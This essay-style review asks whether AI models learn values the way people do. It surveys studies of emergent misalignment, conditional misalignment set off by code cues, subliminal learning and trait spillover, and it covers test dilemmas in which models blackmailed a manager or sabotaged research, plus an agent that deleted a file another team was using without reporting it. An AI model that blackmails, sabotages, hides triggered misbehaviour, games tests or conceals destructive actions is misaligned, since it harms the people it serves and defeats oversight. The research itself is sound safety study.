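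Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

This weakens the claim that the bias is deep but doesn't settle the matter. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright, and "no preference" could be a polite answer learned in post-training. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of recalculating exchange rates, so their test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would still pick one Japanese life over nine American ones. The forced choice would matter if somebody used a model to allocate ambulances and gave it no way to declare a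 tie. Still, Mazeika and colleagues call these biases "deeply ingrained", which seems too strong for a preference that disappears when the model gets a third option.

Other formatting changes have similar effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

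Two papers from 2026 support part of each side's case. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the coherence seen in older models also appears in these newer ones. But the paper also reports that these preferences did not act as incentives in the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which the model is deployed.

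There is better evidence for stable preferences in attitudes to risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers to a standard questionnaire about risk with their judgements of dilemmas. The two were related, more strongly when the models reasoned for longer. At the lowest reasoning level, the relationship held when models rated possible responses to a dilemma, but the team could not detect it when models wrote their own responses.

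A coherent ranking in one format is therefore weaker evidence of a value than it first appears. We would expect a person who valued Japanese lives ten times as much as American ones to show it in many settings, including some where nobody asked about it. The evidence that GPT-4o has this value comes almost entirely from one kind of question.

### Which people?

The average person is a poor standard for deciding whether a judgement is inhuman, because people disagree. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, the average rating for campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners was −1.35, but the standard deviation was 2.93 on a scale from −4 to 4. Some people must have approved strongly, so GPT-4o-mini's rating of 3.81 was within the human range. Its ratings are much stranger when taken together, because hardly anybody would approve of that campaign almost without reservation and also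 condemn shaving an elder and running a marathon honestly.

The treatment of animals is a better candidate for a real difference in values. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* gave models a questionnaire that measures how far somebody puts humans above other species, scored out of 7. A sample of 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6, while the models ranged from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. Many animal rights campaigners would presumably score just as low, so if the scores reflect what the models value, their values are unusual but still within the human range.

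Another standard is how much cultures differ. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 survey questions and compared their answers with those of people in 15 countries. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The country whose opinions a model seems to share may therefore depend on the format of the questions.

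The models also did badly when told to answer as people from a particular country would. The gap between their answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. An automatically improved prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. On these questions, French people's answers would be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than the answers of a model told to respond as a Nigerian.

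Other comparisons suggest that models understate how much people vary. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together near the middle of nearly every scale, which differed markedly from the real survey results. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) cites work in which models missed the diversity of human answers and had more extreme moral preferences than people. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gave models dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that their choices varied with the language of the question and sometimes differed strongly from human preferences.

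In most of the failures to portray a country, the model wrongly predicts people's opinions. A model can misjudge what Nigerians think about religion without caring any less about them, just as a foreign doctor can misunderstand patients and still want them to recover. The mistake matters most when the model has to act on those people's behalf, because it may then fail to do what they would want even if it wants to.

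## When training changes a model's values, does the change spread as it would in a person?

Training experiments come closer than moral dilemmas to showing how a model's values generalize. Researchers train a model to do something narrow, such as writing unsafe code, and then test it on subjects the training didn't cover. If inhuman mistakes predict inhuman values, the change should spread in ways it wouldn't in a person taught the same thing.

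Nobody has run the same experiment on people, though, such as by having programmers study thousands of sabotaged programs and then asking them about politics. The human side of the comparison is therefore mostly judgement, which can easily be biased by a result one has already seen.

### From bad car advice to robbing banks

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it a little further on examples in which a user asked for Python code and the answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't requested and the answer didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on neither secure code nor insecure code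 that users had requested for teaching caused it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result with training data on more everyday subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o misbehave on a set of 44 unrelated prompts, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without any training to refuse harmful requests changed in much the same way.

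The spread has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it showed no misalignment on their main test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

This looks extreme as a change in a person's own character. A mechanic who gave customers bad advice every day might grow more cynical and find it easier to lie again, but many dishonest mechanics are kind to their families, and few go on to recommend robbing banks.

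The way the change spreads looks more human if we compare it to how people judge somebody else. If a contractor kept delivering sabotaged code without telling you, you would suspect them of worse things than bad programming. According to the persona selection model, training on insecure code gives the model similar evidence about the assistant's character, so the model's values shift as your opinion of the contractor would, which is very different from how the contractor's own values would change.

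The explanation is persuasive, but few people seem to have used it to predict the result. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. People may therefore have come up with the "human-like" explanation only after they knew the result.

People also did poorly in a later test of predicting the effects of training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed 21 machine-learning researchers some training sets and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because most sets caused several of the behaviours. Ye and colleagues had searched for sets with surprising effects, so people would presumably do better on ordinary data. The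 number of sets they found is stronger evidence. The collection holds 6,575, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models that the team tried. If training changed models as it changes people, such sets should have been harder to find.

The experiments are also sensitive to how they are run. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially shifts the measured misalignment. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that bad behaviour can spread in one pre-training snapshot of a model but not in another. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models typically contradict themselves a great deal, while leading models rarely do. Some models that seem to have acquired bad values may therefore be broken, which would make them poor evidence of how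 values spread in a working model.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

People judge an act differently when somebody has asked for it. A student who writes a flawed program for a security class isn't sabotaging anyone. A request makes a similar difference for models, and two groups used this to develop a method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

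*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example in three training sets that cause emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, but showed far less of the broad misbehaviour. The method can also separate harmless habits. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example also told the model to speak Spanish, the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

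Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other bad habits: cheating on coding tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing abusive replies. In the coding experiment, every example used to train a small model passed the visible test by writing in the expected answer. Without inoculation, the model learned to cheat. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before training.

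Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. In a simplified calculation, suppose the model gives the answer in a training example probability p. The usual loss, −log p, pushes up the model's score for that answer in proportion to 1 − p. If an ordinary assistant would give a sabotaged answer with probability 0.05, then 1 − p is 0.95. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, 1 − p falls to 0.1.

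The results of Wichers and colleagues partly fit this explanation. In four of five cases, instructions that more strongly produced the bad behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, some instructions protected the model even though none of them made the original model cheat, so the explanation is incomplete.

On the whole, inoculation makes the comparison with people look better, because a request changes what an act reveals about character. But the method is sensitive to wording in a way people aren't. For the model that learned to agree with wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

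### Where the villain comes from

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's internal activity for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something people can recognise. From 2.1 million features, the team picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after bad training. They then strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that most affected its behaviour.

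In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for wrong answers.

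Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken during bad training, and that strengthening some of them again makes the model behave better.

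This is good evidence that the models' concept of badness comes from human writing. But much of that writing is fiction, and the change in the models resembles fiction more than real life. The toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and programmers who start cutting corners don't usually become like that.

The change also seems far easier to undo than a change in a person's character. About 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o's score down to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers brought it to 0.5%. People rarely reform after reading 120 good answers, so this reversal looks more like an actor dropping a role.

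### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Retraining a model on good answers may not fully undo the change. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Afterwards, the models could do well on the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained something related to code. The team calls this conditional misalignment.

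They saw the same thing when they mixed the good and bad examples. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the examples were bad.

Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

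Inoculation didn't fully prevent this. Instructions similar in form to the training instruction could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching also misbehaved when test prompts included cues from that training, so the finding that such training is harmless was incomplete.

It is hard to imagine a person whose morals depend on whether they have to write their answer as a string of code. People do have triggers, and someone who had spent weeks poisoning fish might well behave oddly on a fishing trip. Of the experiments on values, this experiment comes closest to the case of a model that is honest with people but lies to a billing program. A tester who only talked to these models in ordinary sentences would have passed nearly all of them.

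These were small experiments with deliberately bad data. The mixture is realistic, though, because any bad examples that slip into a developer's training data will be mixed with far more good ones.

### Tastes, birds and numbers

Training on harmless material can also have wide effects on a model's values. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became broadly misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The instruction to be evil reduced this effect as well, so the team suggested that the model had treated unpopular tastes as a sign of bad intent. It may have learned that link from fiction that gives villains strange tastes, but this explanation also comes after the fact. We would not expect a person to become malicious from acquiring unpopular tastes.

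Ye and colleagues cite an even odder finding by Betley's group, that training a model on outdated bird names gave it the persona of someone from the 19th century. It would be sensible to guess that someone from that century wrote a list of such names, but a birdwatcher who learned them would still know what year it was.

Subliminal learning is harder to explain in human terms. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model, the teacher, is told to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program removes everything from its output except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains only on what remains, without the instruction. After training, the student is more likely to say it loves cats when asked for its favourite animal.

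Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must share a starting model for the preference to spread. This suggests that the lists carry traces of how that particular network produces numbers, which a differently built network can't learn from. No person could pick up a love of cats from such a list, however carefully they studied it, so this preference clearly spreads in an inhuman way. Researchers have reported that misalignment can spread like this too.

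The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a model's weights alone and learns a small addition to them. For a table of weights W, the trained version is

W + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the size of the addition and r, the rank, limits how complicated it can be. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while B and A together contain only 64,000 at rank 8. The trait passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks, and the best rank varied by animal. When the team trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. They think that a small addition can match the teacher's numbers only by a shortcut that brings the love of cats along with it.

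The effect also depended on whether the test used the same opening instruction as training. One student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with the standard instruction that introduces the model as Qwen. Up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves when the test included that instruction. When the test left it out, at most 13.1% did, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

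That makes subliminal learning less alarming as a way for values to spread by accident. But "artifact" may be too strong a word, because these experiments used small open models, while Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained those two models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of that training.

### Is it easier to learn to be bad in general?

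Emergent misalignment also lets researchers measure inductive bias on values directly, instead of inferring it from errors on images of fingers or silhouettes. The insecure code examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general", so the rule the model learns shows which one its bias favours.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues concluded that models learn the broad rule more easily than the narrow one. If the narrow rule were just as easy to learn, some change in the training procedure ought to produce a model that fits the bad examples equally well but whose other behaviour is unharmed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 schedules for how fast a model learns at each stage of training. None gave a similar or better fit to the training examples along with better behaviour elsewhere. The test covered only one model and one subject, and developers can vary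 more than the schedule.

Wang and colleagues note that Turner's group produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, and by making a rank-1 change to a single table of weights. For a table with 5,000 rows and columns, that means learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. So few numbers are unlikely to hold a whole new set of bad habits, so here too the training probably amplifies something the model already has.

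Wang and colleagues make a similar argument from reinforcement learning, which strengthens those of a model's own answers that score well. Their graders gave o3-mini higher scores for inaccurate answers in one field at a time. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a score contains far less information than a written example. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify".

A preference for broad rules about character doesn't seem especially inhuman. People also assume that somebody who cheats customers will probably cheat elsewhere, and a model that extends bad behaviour broadly might do the same with good behaviour. But a broad rule has an advantage only while it fits the examples. Once developers mix in good answers to ordinary questions, the examples no longer fit "behave badly in general" but still fit "behave badly when code is involved". This would explain why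 Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment after mixing. It also means that good examples can push a model from a recognisable kind of bad behaviour towards a stranger one.

### Twenty-four traits

Single experiments are easy to choose for effect, so a survey of many traits is more informative. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used 24 traits, including honesty, cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models towards each trait in turn, using 50 example answers, and had another model score the results on all 24. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

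S(A → B) = score on B after training towards A − score on B before,

measured roughly in standard deviations of the scores for B.

Among people, some traits tend to go together. The team matched each trait to its nearest equivalent in personality psychology and had Claude Opus 5.5 list the known correlations between them. If models changed along human lines, those correlations should predict the spillover. The team compared this prediction with several others, where 1 would mean that a method ranked the effects perfectly:

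| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Average effect of training towards other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The same training in the other two models | 0.71 |

Human psychology has some predictive value. In all three models, the traits fell into the same three groups, which look fairly familiar from people. One combined narcissism with power-seeking and flattery, another had kindness at one end and spite and punitiveness at the other, and the third combined honesty with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

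But other models are a much better guide than people are. Squaring the correlations suggests that human traits account for roughly 10% of the variation and the other models for roughly 50%. Models' mistakes showed the same pattern.

Some results would be surprising in a person. Training towards cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring towards users. It also raised their willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 and their punitiveness by 0.62. Training towards virtue ethics, the view that good conduct comes from good character, raised spitefulness by 0.56. Other results would make sense in a person. For example, training models to claim that they were sentient raised their drive for self-preservation by 1.10, the largest spillover from a benign trait to a worrying one.

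The comparison with people may understate how similar models are to them, because correlations between people show which traits occur together, not what happens when someone acquires one of those traits. Cooperative people may tend to be kind, but teaching a selfish person to cooperate wouldn't necessarily make them kinder.

Much of the spillover also had little to do with the trait being trained. The average effect of training towards other traits predicted the result at 0.58. Whatever the trait, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to drift back towards its state before post-training, becoming less caring towards users and more willing to help with harmful requests. The training method mattered too, since the spillover from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model points in the right direction but leaves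 a lot unexplained.

Each of their experiments ran only once, so chance affects the individual figures. The overall pattern is more reliable because it held across three models from two families.

### Teaching good values

Developers want to know whether good lessons spread as readily as bad ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in tests that put it in a fictional dilemma. In one test, the model learned that a manager planned to shut it down and found evidence of the manager's affair. Some models blackmailed the manager. The other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

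The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. This lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

They got the same improvement from conversations that looked quite different from the tests. In these, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

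Training on advice also carried over better to other kinds of misconduct, and the model trained this way did best overall on a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never used blackmail. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not get that training.

In some ways this is how a good teacher would expect people to learn. A child who understands why stealing is wrong needs fewer examples than one who has only memorised a list of things not to take. But a person who had turned down ten thousand chances to blackmail or sabotage somebody would presumably cut their misconduct by more than a third. In the sabotage test, Claude also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, as though it had good character only in one role. After training on documents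 about the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

Those documents, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before post-training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chat and agentic work, the choice of documents made little difference.

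The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic also later trained its model to be harmless, which would tend to preserve what it had learned from the documents, whereas OpenAI later trained its model to reason. Good lessons may therefore last only if later training supports them.

This gives the firm with the invoices a reason to be wary of only adding more chats in which the model tells people the truth. Kutasov and colleagues' results favour teaching the model why honesty matters and training it in more varied settings. In one experiment, adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chats made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

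## Has the link between human-likeness and value learning been tested directly?

Hunter and colleagues measured how traits spread in three models, but not how human-like those models' mistakes were. A direct test of the inference from errors to values would measure both in the same models and check whether they correlate. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest experiment uses representational alignment instead of errors, meaning the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar.

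### Similar acts, similar verdicts

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot assistant whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The owner wants the robot to avoid other harmful acts without first trying each one. Whether it does depends on which acts it treats as similar to stealing candy.

The idea can be applied to the invoice. Suppose a model has learned that lying to a customer and lying to a colleague are both bad, and gives each a value of −1. It now has to value a false "yes" to a supplier's billing program. Wynn and colleagues analyse a learner that uses Gaussian process regression, a standard method that predicts the value of a new case from the values of known cases and the similarities between them all. If the new act is equally similar to both known acts, then

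predicted value = c(y₀ + y₁) / (s + p),

where y₀ and y₁ are the values of the known acts, c is the similarity of the new act to each of them, p is the similarity between the two known acts, and s is the variance, or the similarity of an act to itself.

Let s be 1 and p be 0.2. A learner with c = 0.6 predicts 0.6 × (−2) / 1.2, or −1.0, so it rates lying to the program as bad as lying to a customer or a colleague. A learner with c = 0.3 predicts −0.5, so it rates lying to the program half as bad. The two learners had the same lessons and agree about customers and colleagues, but if the money saved by lying is worth 0.7 to each of them, only the second will lie to the program.

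In this simple setting, the similarities are the learner's inductive bias, so the formula shows how premise 3 could be true. It also shows that some differences from people matter more than others. If a learner has the human value for c but overrates the similarity between the two known lies (p = 0.5 instead of 0.2), its prediction moves only from −1.0 to −0.8. An error of the same size in c moved it to −0.5. The prediction depends most on how the learner relates new cases to the ones it was taught, which a test that uses only familiar cases can't reveal.

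### Fifty acts and ten values

Wynn and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated acts with made-up moral scores. They gave each learner a table of similarities between acts, which was based on those scores and then corrupted by varying amounts. Across more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, the table's accuracy correlated with average reward at between 0.65 and 0.75. With a bad enough table, a learner did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each act separately.

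They then used 50 short descriptions of acts, adapted from a collection of moral scenarios about justice. One is "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and others describe refusing to pay a taxi driver and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated how similar the acts were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the acts from 0 to 100 on ten scales, such as honesty, fairness and compassion, with 20 people per scale.

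The team also obtained similarities from 20 language models. Sixteen of these turn each text into a list of numbers, and the team used the distance between two lists to measure how similar the texts were to the model. The team asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate each pair. The correlation with people's similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 for Doc2Vec, an early system, to 0.40 for GPT-4, so none of the models was very human-like by this measure.

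A simple learner then used each model's similarities. In the basic procedure, the learner was offered a random 10 of the 50 acts at each of 1,000 steps. It picked one, received a reward close to the human rating of that act, and updated its estimates. In the experiments with human ratings, the learner could choose from only 25 of the acts while learning. It then chose from the other 25 for another 1,000 steps without further learning, to test how well it generalized. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the act below 50.

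The team repeated this 100 times for each language model and each scale. The table shows how the human-likeness of a model's similarities correlated with the learner's results:

| What people rated | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on new acts | Bad choices on new acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
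| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Effect on social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Effect on popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten scales, learners with more human-like similarities did better on acts they had never tried. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. As the formula predicts, the similarities between old and new acts mattered most. For honesty, their correlation with reward on new acts was 0.60, compared with 0.35 for similarities among old acts.

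The results for safety during learning are weaker. On four scales, including morality, the more human-like learners made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these choices were acts rated just below 50, and that the same learners chose far fewer acts rated near zero.

Two further experiments suggest that the similarities caused the improvement. In the first, the team gradually blended each model's similarities with people's, and every learner improved. In the second, a learner using people's similarities made about 75 bad choices in 1,000 on new acts on the honesty scale, while a learner using similarities based only on the length of each description made about 547.

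### How far the result reaches

Wynn and colleagues' study is evidence of a link between how a system sees acts and how it extends values, but we can learn little from it about errors such as miscounted fingers, because it compared judgements about the same acts that the learner later had to value. People may rate stealing a quarter and cheating a taxi driver as similar partly because both are wrong, in which case their ratings already contain some of the moral answer. We would need a different experiment to learn whether human-like judgements about silhouettes or legs help with honesty.

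The learners were also much simpler than a chatbot. Their measure of which acts are similar stayed fixed, and they learned only which acts people rate highly, whereas training a language model can change what it treats as similar. The sample of acts was narrow, and hardly any involved telling somebody something false, so even the honesty scale is not a close match for the invoice example. The raters were English speakers in the United States.

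The study also included only 20 models, so a correlation of 0.13 could easily be chance, yet the paper reports nearly all of its correlations as highly significant. The calculation presumably counted each run separately, even though repeated runs with the same model's similarities don't add independent models to the sample.

When Wynn and colleagues replaced the simple learners with nine chatbots that chose acts directly, the correlation between human-likeness and reward fell to only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Most of the chatbots averaged less than one bad choice, so there was little variation to explain. Developers had probably already trained them heavily on moral judgements of this kind. The weak result may therefore mean that the test was too easy, or that a model with unusual similarity judgements can still learn ordinary verdicts from enough examples. The experiment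 can't distinguish between these explanations, which have quite different implications for unfamiliar cases.

### Reading values from somebody's actions

Some researchers think an AI system can't learn human values without human-like concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), works out one version of this argument mathematically.

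It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what somebody wants from what they do. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through another building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows will conclude she prefers fast food.

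The remedy is to infer two things at once. If R is what Alice wants, T̃ is how she thinks the city works and ζ is the route she takes, the program should calculate

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

The usual method replaces T̃ with the true layout. Rane and colleagues show that the resulting loss in performance can be as large as

γ/(1 − γ)² × (largest reward) × (largest gap between Alice's picture and the truth),

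where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9 the first factor is 90, and with γ at 0.99 it is 9,900. A small misunderstanding can therefore be very costly in a long task, though the formula gives only the worst case.

The team tested both methods on small mazes in which some walls had passages that a walker might not notice. In the hardest case, the walker's preferred goal could be reached only through a passage in two of the three mazes. The usual method confidently picked the wrong goal, while the joint method picked the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% got each of the other three right. So people take account of what others fail to notice, but not perfectly.

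The machine in this example made no error about the city. It had a better map than Alice did, and it misjudged what she wanted because it assumed she had the same map. A system with no inhuman errors could therefore still misunderstand what people want. Conversely, a program that miscounts fingers might model Alice's beliefs quite well. The experiment also included only one kind of misunderstanding, which the researchers had built into the joint method in advance. And it concerned learning what someone else values, which a system could do well without caring about what it learned.

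### From errors to similarities

For these results to support the argument from odd errors, we would also need to know how well a system's errors reveal its similarity to humans. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a 2023 review by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, explains that when two systems behave differently, they differ in how they represent things, in how they turn those representations into answers, or in both. The wrong count for the five-legged puma may mostly reflect a difference in how representations are turned into answers, since the vision encoders had registered the extra leg.

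Muttenthaler and colleagues also cite Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who found that models with either very high or very low representational alignment with people could learn new tasks from a few examples, while those in between needed much more data. If the same pattern held for values, making a very inhuman model somewhat more human-like could at first make it worse at learning them. But the pattern may well not hold, because the standard for a right answer about values is human.

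No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether human-like errors correlate with human-like generalization on values across models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) is closely related, but its title indicates that it uses representations of values as the predictor, not error patterns. For now, the evidence for a link is that errors can reveal something about representations, and that representations of acts can affect how simple learners generalize, but nobody has connected the two.

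### Equally capable models that cheat at different rates

Cheating rates offer an indirect check on this link. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

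In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Fable in 4.1% and Neon in 8.0%. The top three models in this capability ranking therefore differ about tenfold in how often they cheat. The ratio is uncertain because such low rates depend on very few runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

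The rates also vary a lot between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate for Opus 5.5. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company's models probably share much of their data and design, so differences this large suggest that behavior depends heavily on the details of training.

This counts against the idea that a model's general ability determines its conduct, but the argument from odd errors doesn't need that idea, because it concerns error patterns rather than overall scores. Astra and Neon could have similar scores but quite different errors, and those errors might predict their cheating. Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that strong models tend to share wrong answers. If these three models do too, their shared errors can't explain why one cheats ten times as often as another, but nobody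 has published a comparison of their errors.

Cheating is also not especially inhuman, since people game targets too, and Gray Swan's figures have no human baseline. A model may have a low cheating rate because its developer trained against this kind of cheating, which wouldn't show how the model would treat a billing program.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with a large, varied set of models. If the true correlation between human-like errors and human-like values were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it. That number is feasible, since Hoak and colleagues compared 144 image networks. Getting independent models is harder, because many share training data and some learn from the outputs of others. Researchers would have to group closely related models into families and check whether any correlation also appears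 within families.

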